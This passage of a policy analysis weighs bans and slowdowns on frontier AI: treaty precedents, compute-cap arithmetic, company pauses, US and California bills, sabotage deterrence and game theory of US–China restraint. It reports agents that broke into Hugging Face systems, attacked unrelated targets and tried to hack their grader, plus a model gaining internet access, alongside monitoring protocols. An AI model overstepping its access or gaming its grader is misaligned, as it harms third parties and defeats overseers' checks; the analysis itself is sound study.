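The nuclear precedent is the most encouraging one for inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities, using over 1,400 cameras. However, India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The world has survived these four additional nuclear powers, but if Scher and colleagues are right that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban on AI would have to prevent every such failure.

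The Biological Weapons Convention is closer in form to a ban on AGI, since it prohibits development as well as use. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, and its members have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. It also lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member did so in its first 25 years, perhaps because such powers are too provocative to use.

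Human cloning shows that a ban can hold without strong enforcement when few people want what it forbids. The 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning isn't binding, but many countries outlaw the cloning of babies. There is no confirmed case of a cloned child. The related taboo on creating babies from gene-edited embryos held until 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins. China sent him to prison, and the harm was limited to a few people.

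Barnett and Scher accept that no precedent fits well. Earlier bans often covered technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will be profitable and useful in war long before it reaches the point where they think progress must stop. AI chips also have many harmless uses, so inspectors have to know what a chip is being used for as well as where it is.

States have sometimes given up weapons they valued. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. But even though battleships are easy to count, the limits collapsed in the 1930s after Japan withdrew. Scher and colleagues say that precedents show such measures are possible but don't show that they will work.

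### What a ban could cost

A ban would delay whatever good AGI might do. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, argues that people could get almost everything they want from narrower tools under human control. It admits that cures for diseases would take longer, but says that humanity can wait until AGI is safe and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards".

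People who die during a ban would not benefit from AGI developed after it. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a ban lasts twenty years and AGI would have prevented 5% of deaths in that time. The ban would then result in 60 million more deaths, or 0.75% of a world population of eight billion. Counting only the lives of those eight billion people, the ban is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AGI would have prevented half of all deaths, the ban has to lower that chance by more than 7.5 points. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% might support the ban in either case, but someone who puts it at 1% would have to oppose it in the second. Considering future generations and the quality of people's lives would change the calculation, but much of the disagreement is about how many deaths AGI would prevent and how likely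 extinction is.

A ban would also give governments a great deal of power to track chips, question researchers and decide which AI projects could proceed. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a reasonable answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but others would see the ban as a lot of surveillance for little benefit. The draft's safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and shared control, do little for third countries. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors, and either could refuse for commercial reasons.

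Secret programmes are a further danger. The draft does not eliminate AI chips, so a government that expelled the inspectors could quickly start training in its own data centres. If the world instead destroyed its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and monitor them. They also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Small projects could be harder to stop than large ones, since a few researchers with an unusual idea might need only ordinary computers. The draft relies partly on insiders to report such projects, and offers whistle-blowers and their families asylum.

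Finally, a ban could make the eventual restart more dangerous. If hardware kept improving while training stood still, developers would have far more computing power when the ban ended. This is known as a hardware overhang. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, the same budget would buy 32 times as much after a ten-year ban. AI could then make years of progress in one jump, and researchers would have less chance to notice problems along the way.

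To prevent this, the draft would restrict research on better chips and let the Council limit how many chips the world makes each year. Governments could also raise the training limit gradually when the ban ended, but only if they ended it on purpose. If the ban collapsed in a crisis, rivals would race with every chip they had. The objection is therefore strongest against bans that limit training but not chipmaking, and against any ban likely to collapse.

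### Political support in late 2026

Supporters of a ban have had draft treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. But when Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still said the political will for it did not exist.

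Polls suggest that American voters might tolerate strong action on AI, but they don't show that voters want a ban. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026), 64% of adults said development was too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said it was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival. People who think AI is moving too fast might be satisfied with a slowdown, and might object to a treaty that gave Chinese inspectors a veto over American research.

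Claims Journal reports that Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about the danger. Even a complete win would bind only American companies. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese developer would catch up about six months later.

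## Could development be slowed without being stopped?

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Pacing would slow development without banning it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) compares it to flattening a curve. He prefers it to a pause, which he thinks might leave everyone worse off, but complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

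Four things could slow AI without stopping it, and one of them requires no decision at all.

| Source | Example | What would end the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A regulator licenses training runs, approves models before release or caps computing power | Lawmakers change the rules, or developers get round them |
| Developers' own pauses | A company stops training until its safeguards improve | The company decides it is ready |
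| Threats between states | One government threatens to sabotage another's data centres | A project becomes too secret or too well protected to sabotage |
| Physical scarcity | Developers can't get enough chips, memory or electricity | Suppliers catch up |

### How much time a compute cap buys

Suppose a law caps the computing power of every training run, and AI becomes dangerous at F times the cap. Developers can still get there legally, because better algorithms achieve more with the same computation. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every d months, they need log₂(F) doublings, which take

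d × log₂(F) / 12 years.

With F = 100, this is 6.6 years if d is 12 and 4.4 years if d is 8. Lowering the cap by a factor of ten adds only 2.2 years when d is 8.

The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. Their data end in 2023, before AI did much AI research, so d is probably shorter now. OpenAI has said that the cost of a given level of intelligence has fallen about 40-fold a year, or by half every 2.3 months, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push*. This isn't an estimate of d, because prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition.

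The formula gives the time until danger under a cap, but danger would also have taken some time to arrive without one. If developers would otherwise double the computing power of their largest training runs every six months, the cap delays danger only by the difference between the two middle columns below, again with F = 100.

| d (months) | Time to danger with the cap | Time to danger without it | Delay |
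|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.6 years | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 8 | 4.4 years | 1.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 4 | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 0.8 | 5.3 months | 4.7 months | 19 days |

The bottom row shows what might happen once AI can do all AI research. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* suggests that software progress might then become ten times as fast, though bottlenecks could prevent this. If progress did speed up that much, a cap on training would be almost useless unless governments had introduced it years earlier.

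F and d are uncertain and can change, although the calculation treats them as known and fixed. If danger begins at ten times the cap instead of a hundred, the 4.4 years become 2.2. A cap might also lengthen d, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. But a cap on single training runs leaves companies free to do any number of small experiments, and to run finished models for longer or in more copies. Aguirre would therefore also cap the computing power used to run AI, partly to stop it from operating too quickly. A regulator could also halve the training cap every d months to offset improvements in algorithms. After ten halvings, the cap would be about a thousandth of the original, and inspectors would have to monitor far more hardware, including ordinary machines.

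Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping a company's entire research effort. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making AI more capable and 19% on serving customers. They would move most of that 64% to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

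To enforce this, each company would record what every chip was doing, classify the work and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean believe that extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Classifying the work is the hardest part, because research that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every other plan for slowing AI would need similar records, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

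Regulators could instead impose a deployment lag, which would prevent a company from using its newest models for AI research until they reached a certain age. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find that a compute cap slows progress immediately, while a lag has more effect in the long term. Ideally, they would have regulators use both.

### What developers have done on their own

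OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in which a swarm of its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Around the same time, OpenAI found early evidence that its model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the response. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that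 it is a false alarm. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The next pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief as saying that the model fell short of the company's alignment standards. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

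These pauses show that a leading company will accept some delay, but they lasted only about 25 days in total. Even if OpenAI had stopped all its work for that long, it would have given up about 17% growth in its models' time horizons, assuming these double every 3.6 months. The pauses' main value may be the better safeguards that OpenAI built during them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI now argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The proposal is based on the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI.

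By September Anthropic's view had changed too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build itself, and that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and that this delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company has also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

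Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, can hardly find words for how inadequate he finds Anthropic's offer. He supposes that AI needs six more generations to go from the start of rapid self-improvement to an extremely dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, and the real delay would be shorter because the older models would continue doing research during each wait. Six 90-day waits would total almost 18 months, which might matter.

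Each company would fall less far behind its rivals if they slowed down together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised the idea of a voluntary pause alongside rivals at a staff meeting in September. On 30 November OpenAI proposed a series of shared thresholds. Before taking a model past each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people could monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how to pass the check. Companies may also need the government's help to make such a deal. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

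### Bills in Congress and California

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards, so it might not slow a developer at all unless the government blocked a model.
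- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That alone wouldn't prevent the company from using the model in its own research.
- The SAFE AI Act, so far only a draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that it includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

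Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would directly slow AI development. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and at the recent pace time horizons would double five times before then. The regulator would also need a way to measure capability. OpenAI has suggested using, among other tests, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but a company could improve its models in ways that perplexity does not measure.

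California might act sooner. In December Josh Becker, a state senator, introduced SB 27, which would combine a cap on the share of computing power used for AI research with a deployment lag, both from April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and think it might gain a year, though they call that quite optimistic. The bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the lag, and it exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model below that threshold may beat an older, larger one, so a company could do its research with small models and avoid much of the law. Independent checks on how companies use their computing power would start only in October 2028.

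Companies will try to influence these rules. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked in October. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill would be weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei called for legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

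The American government can move quickly when it wants to. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. But the order did not limit how fast Anthropic could build new ones.

### Threats of sabotage

Governments that can't agree to limit AI development might still impose limits on each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. A state that expects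 sabotage has little reason to try, so the threat alone could keep development slow.

Barnett and Scher describe a similar scenario, Threat of Sabotage, and say it stays stable only if states can both see and damage one another's projects. If a state has a 70% chance of noticing a bid for dominance in time and a 70% chance of stopping a bid it has noticed, it will fail to stop about half of all bids.

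Barnett and Scher think that projects were probably visible and vulnerable enough in 2025, when frontier training required many thousands of advanced chips. Automated research makes a project harder to see, because a data centre where AI agents are improving algorithms might look from the outside like one serving customers. Supporters of MAIM can reply that states also have spies and hackers inside rival projects, and that a large data centre is hard to hide.

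A project's security must also be strong enough to keep its models away from terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments in. Companies have little reason to aim for that. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI isolated more of its research systems from the internet to contain its own models, which probably also made those systems harder for foreign hackers to reach. The government behind a project could also spread it over many sites and keep copies of the model elsewhere. Sabotage might then only delay the project, although repeated delays would be enough to throttle development.

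It is also unclear what should provoke an attack. If superintelligence arrives in many small steps, as Mazarr expects, a state may never see one that justifies bombing a data centre, and if it waits for certainty it may act too late. Governments could announce a limit in advance, such as a maximum size for training runs, but better algorithms would make any fixed limit out of date. Nuclear deterrence has worked without perfectly clear limits, but a nuclear attack is much easier to recognise than an AI project that is about to succeed.

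The most serious objection is that sabotage could start the conflict it is meant to prevent, which is one reason Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high. Covert attacks that spoil software and hurt nobody are less likely to escalate, but a state that can't tell who attacked it may retaliate against the wrong country. MAIM looks more useful as a temporary brake than a lasting arrangement, and Barnett and Scher would like states to move from it to an agreement with proper inspections.

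### Slowing agents but not tools

A government could also restrict only some kinds of AI. In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies future technologies, published a scenario called the Tool AI Pathway, written by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers after interviews with experts. In this scenario, developers keep making AI more powerful but limit its agency, meaning its ability to pursue goals by itself. Researchers might get systems that propose drugs, check proofs or simulate materials, but a person would decide what to do next.

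The scenario explores the hope, also found in Aguirre's essay, that tools could largely replace AGI. Aguirre, whom Petrini and Erkers consulted, suggests using the law to encourage such tools. He wants strict liability for autonomous, general and highly intelligent AI, with a safe harbour for developers of limited and controllable systems. The most dangerous systems would also need guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed them. No company would have to stop work, but tools would become cheaper to insure and quicker to approve than agents.

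This kind of limit holds society back less than a general slowdown, because medical and scientific tools can still develop at full speed. But it has become harder to introduce. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, AI still lagged in autonomy, among other abilities. Companies now sell agents that work for hours with little supervision, so a government would have to take popular products away from people who depend on them. Tools also require human attention. A company whose staff approve every step will often lose to a competitor that lets its agents act without approval, and a tired employee who approves everything provides little control.

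### Shortages of chips, memory and power

Shortages already limit AI companies without any need for enforcement. Siddiqui reports that in September heavy use of Astra left OpenAI so short of computing power that it temporarily stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). But the agency also says that delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding growth back. Planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what local grids can now support.

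The earlier model gives a rough idea of the effect. With d = 8 and F = 100, AI reaches the danger point in 1.9 years if the computing power of the largest training runs doubles every six months. If shortages slow that to a doubling every two years, AI reaches it in 3.3 years, about 1.4 years later.

AI companies can avoid part of the memory shortage by outbidding other buyers. The market researcher IDC says AI companies now take about half of available memory capacity and expects phone shipments to fall about 14% in 2026, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). So the shortage may be limiting phone shipments more than AI development. Similarly, OpenAI turned away new subscribers instead of cutting its research.

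A planned slowdown can protect safety work, as Larsen and Dean's proposal would. In a shortage of hardware or electricity, each company decides what to give up, and a company worried about its rivals may cut back on monitoring first. A shortage also ends once suppliers build enough factories and power stations, whether or not anyone has learned to control the next generation of AI.

### The value of extra time

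Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these faults directly. He believes even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

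Others think the necessary research will take much longer. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Larsen and Dean also say that the year their cap might gain would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable.

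A one-year delay would lead to a twentieth as many deaths as the twenty-year ban considered earlier, so to be worthwhile it only has to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points if AGI would prevent 5% of deaths, or about 0.4 points if it would prevent half. Amodei and Lifland would both expect a well-used year to lower the risk by more than that, so they disagree mostly about what should follow it. But the calculation depends on the delay lowering the risk, and a delay could raise the risk if the careful developers are the ones who slow down.

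### Whether careless developers gain

When only the most careful company slows down, the others catch up or move further ahead. Anthropic's 14-day wait binds only Anthropic, and a rival two weeks behind could use that time to catch up. This is a good reason to prefer laws that bind every large developer in a country, but a national law still does not cover foreign ones.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months of research. As AI does more of the work, that computing power increasingly supplies extra researchers and workers. If American companies spend 15% of nine units of computing power on capabilities research, and Chinese companies spend 64% of one unit, the Americans still have 1.35 units for research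 to China's 0.64. But if three American companies split their total equally, each has 0.45, and a Chinese government that pooled the country's chips could overtake each of them. Parrack considers this objection and the risk that export controls fail.

Slowing American developers might also slow Chinese ones. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The effect depends on the type of throttle. A cap on research makes the best American models weaker than they would have been, so there is less to copy. A deployment lag that covers only a developer's own research, like the one in SB 27, lets the developer sell a new model immediately. During the lag, any customer could use the model to build better AI, but its developer could not.

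## Would rivals keep to a ban or a slowdown?

The United States may have enough spare computing power to slow down alone for a while, but a ban or a lasting slowdown would need China's cooperation. Each government would have to decide whether to keep the agreement without being sure what the other was doing. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show when keeping the agreement makes sense.

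### A race between two states

Suppose two states each choose, without seeing the other's choice, either to race towards AGI or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6, in arbitrary units. The winner of a race gets 10 and the loser gets 0. A state that races alone always wins, and if both race, each has an even chance. But racing may cause a catastrophe, in which case each state gets −20 instead.

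At low risk, the chance of catastrophe is 5% if one state races and 10% if both do. A lone racer expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, and its rival expects −0.05 × 20 = −1. If both race, each expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5. At high risk, the chances are 20% and 30%. The table shows what a state can expect in each case.

| Risk | The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
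| Low (5% or 10%) | Hold back | 6 | −1 |
| Low (5% or 10%) | Race | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| High (20% or 30%) | Hold back | 6 | −4 |
| High (20% or 30%) | Race | 4 | −2.5 |

When the risk is low, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race, and each ends up with 2.5 when it could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and signing a treaty doesn't solve it, because each state would still gain by breaking the treaty.

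When the risk is high, a state does better to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back (a payoff of 6 rather than 4), and to race if it expects its rival to race (−2.5 rather than −4). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each run after a hare. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 43% likely to do the same. If the risks were 15% and 25%, it would need to be at least 78% sure.

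Promises alone can't create that confidence. A state that secretly planned to race would make the same promise, because it would get 4 if its rival believed it and −2.5 if its rival raced too.

A state can sometimes do better by staying out of the race even when its rival is racing. If a second racer raised the risk from 20% to 40%, joining would be worth −5 and staying out −4, so the state would hold back. A government would make this choice only if it believed that its own project would add a great deal to the danger.

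### What leaders believe

Nobody knows the real risks, so governments would have to act on their estimates. With these payoffs, racing alone stops being worthwhile once the lone racer's risk exceeds about 13%. The value of winning matters too. If winning is worth 7 instead of 10, a lone racer at 5% risk expects only 5.65, and an agreement can hold. If winning is worth 15, a lone racer at 20% risk expects 8, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. A government that expects the first mover to dominate the world might therefore break an agreement it would keep if it expected only a commercial lead. Fearon's argument that AGI won't defeat nuclear deterrence is indirect support for the view that agreements could hold.

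Rivals will keep to a ban or a slowdown only if both governments are worried about the risk. Suppose American leaders believe the high estimates of that risk and Chinese leaders believe the low ones. China will race whatever the United States does. If the Americans realise this, they will race too, even though they think a race will probably leave both countries worse off than if neither had started.

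The leader in a race also has less reason to want an agreement. If the United States had a 90% chance of winning an open race at a low risk of 10%, it would expect 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 20 = 6.1, slightly more than it would get from mutual restraint. China would expect −1.1 and should be eager for a deal. When the leader opposes restraint and the country behind favours it, their positions in the race may explain the disagreement just as well as any difference in their concern for safety.

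In Two Moonshots, an exercise RAND ran six times, participants' beliefs about what could be gained from AGI affected their advice. Led by a simulated national security adviser, they had to recommend how the American president should respond to events in a scenario. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company asked for government support, saying it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI.

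Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. This fits the game, but people who already favoured a hard line may have been readier to believe in this advantage, and the exercise couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

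Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that a government might attack a rival's project because it feared a disarming first strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible.

### Races that last for years

The simple game assumes that each state chooses once and that a lone racer always wins. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, relax both assumptions. One of their two countries is certain to build AGI, and each chooses only between a cautious pace and a faster one, so their model describes a slowdown better than a ban. The first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A cautious country has a probability x, below one half, of beating a fast one. Fast development by either country imposes an expected cost c on both. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if

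(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the left-hand side, mutual caution is stable, though mutual racing is too.

For example, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2. The left-hand side is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20 for each country, going fast is tempting until the risk reaches 12%. If the losing country got 8 instead of 2, perhaps because the winner shared its technology, a risk above 3% would be enough to make caution stable. A credible promise to share the benefits could therefore partly replace a treaty. But the promise would have to be very credible, because the loser could not enforce it against a winner that had become much stronger.

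In most games that people play repeatedly, they can discourage cheating by threatening to retaliate later. AGI weakens that threat, because whoever builds it may no longer care about retaliation. Abraham and colleagues represent this by ending the game when AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that it doesn't arrive in a given round. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual caution is stable when

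C − F > [(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c].

Here C is what a country gets per round before AGI if both are cautious, and F is what it would get by going fast alone. In the same example with a 5% risk, c = 1 and the last bracket is 1.4. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, C has to exceed F by only 0.16. If the chance is 50%, the gap has to be 1.4, about nine times as large. So governments that wait until AGI looks close before they negotiate will find an agreement much harder to keep.

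Even 0.16 may be too much to hope for, since better AI usually earns more money straight away. But if each country threatens to go fast for ever once the other cheats, and AGI is still unlikely in any given round, caution only has to leave each country better off than a race in which both go fast. That is more plausible, because two racing countries can spend vast sums without either gaining on the other.

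Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repeated play. Root also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the contest less stable. Cooperation to stop AGI from spreading becomes possible only when the model includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment.

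In both models, therefore, shared danger is the main reason to cooperate, but in Root's a failure to cooperate leads to sabotage as well as faster research. Neither model can predict what Washington or Beijing will do, because the payoffs are assumptions. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real governments may have different payoffs, hold private information and be unsure of each other's actions. They assume that the danger is the same whether one country races or both do. If a second racer would make matters much worse, there is somewhat more reason to hope for restraint than their model suggests.

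### What inspectors could see

Retaliation works only if a state can tell that its rival has cheated. Inspection can deter cheating even when the risk is low, and it doesn't have to catch every cheat, but it does have to catch them early. Suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a cheat early enough for the honest state to join the race on equal terms. The cheat's expected payoff is then 8.5(1 − d) + 2.5d, which is less than the 6 it would get by complying once d exceeds about 42%. If the prize were 12 instead of 10, d would have to exceed 63%.

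How quickly a rival could cheat depends on how many chips it has. The next table shows a secret training run on H100 chips that uses 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. It assumes that each chip, with its cooling and other equipment, draws about 1.4 kilowatts.

| Chips | Power needed | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 megawatts | 32 years |
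| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 12 days |

A training run at a small hidden site would take so long that inspectors would have years to look for the site. Known sites may be the biggest danger to an agreement, because a government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 chips could finish the run in under two weeks.

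These times will shrink. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a run that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need a tenth as many in about 27 months. The site with 1,000 chips could then finish in four months instead of three years. Using chips newer and faster than the H100 would shorten the run further, as might combining several hidden sites.

Each way of checking compliance can miss different kinds of violations. The warning times below are rough estimates because no government has operated a system of such checks for AI.

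| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Construction of large data centres | Small sites, and what any site is computing | Many months before a new site opens |
| Chip sales and factory records | Missing or diverted shipments | Chips that owners hid before the count began | Weeks or months, while the cheat assembles a cluster |
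| Inspectors and sensors inside data centres | Training runs above the limit | Forbidden work disguised as permitted work | Days, if the site is large |
| Spies and whistle-blowers | Secret projects and research | Projects with very few human staff | Anything from years to none |
| Tests of released models | A sudden jump in ability | Models that a developer keeps in-house | None, because the cheating has already worked |

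No method reliably detects a better algorithm, which may fill only a few pages and can cross a border in a researcher's head. Small experiments are almost as hard to detect, because a room with a few dozen chips looks like any other office computer room. A ban on large training runs is therefore much easier to check than a ban on research, and a slowdown that lets large data centres keep working is harder to check than a ban that shuts them. CNAS advises the American government to develop a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models. Such tracking would help with or without a treaty.

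In the same collection as Mueller, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. A nuclear plant has visible equipment with few other uses, but civilian and military AI can be the same software on the same chips. Inspectors who saw enough to tell them apart would also see military and commercial secrets. A government that meant to obey the agreement might therefore still refuse inspections, and its rival couldn't tell whether it was cheating.

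Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel". Its members would use watermarks, special hardware or safety protocols so that others could tell military AI from civilian AI. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of valuable markets. This could help states check promises about weapons, but it would do little for a ban on AGI, because the ban would cover civilian AGI too.

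A slowdown without good inspection could even increase the danger. Sarah Kreps argues that conflict is most likely during a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can't tell how advanced their rivals are, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. A secretive slowdown would lengthen that period. Miles Brundage, by contrast, argues that speed is the problem, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. His argument is stronger, because Kreps's depends on openness, which seems unlikely between rivals who think a small lead is very valuable. But hers still counts against any slowdown that governments can't verify.

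### Talks between Washington and Beijing

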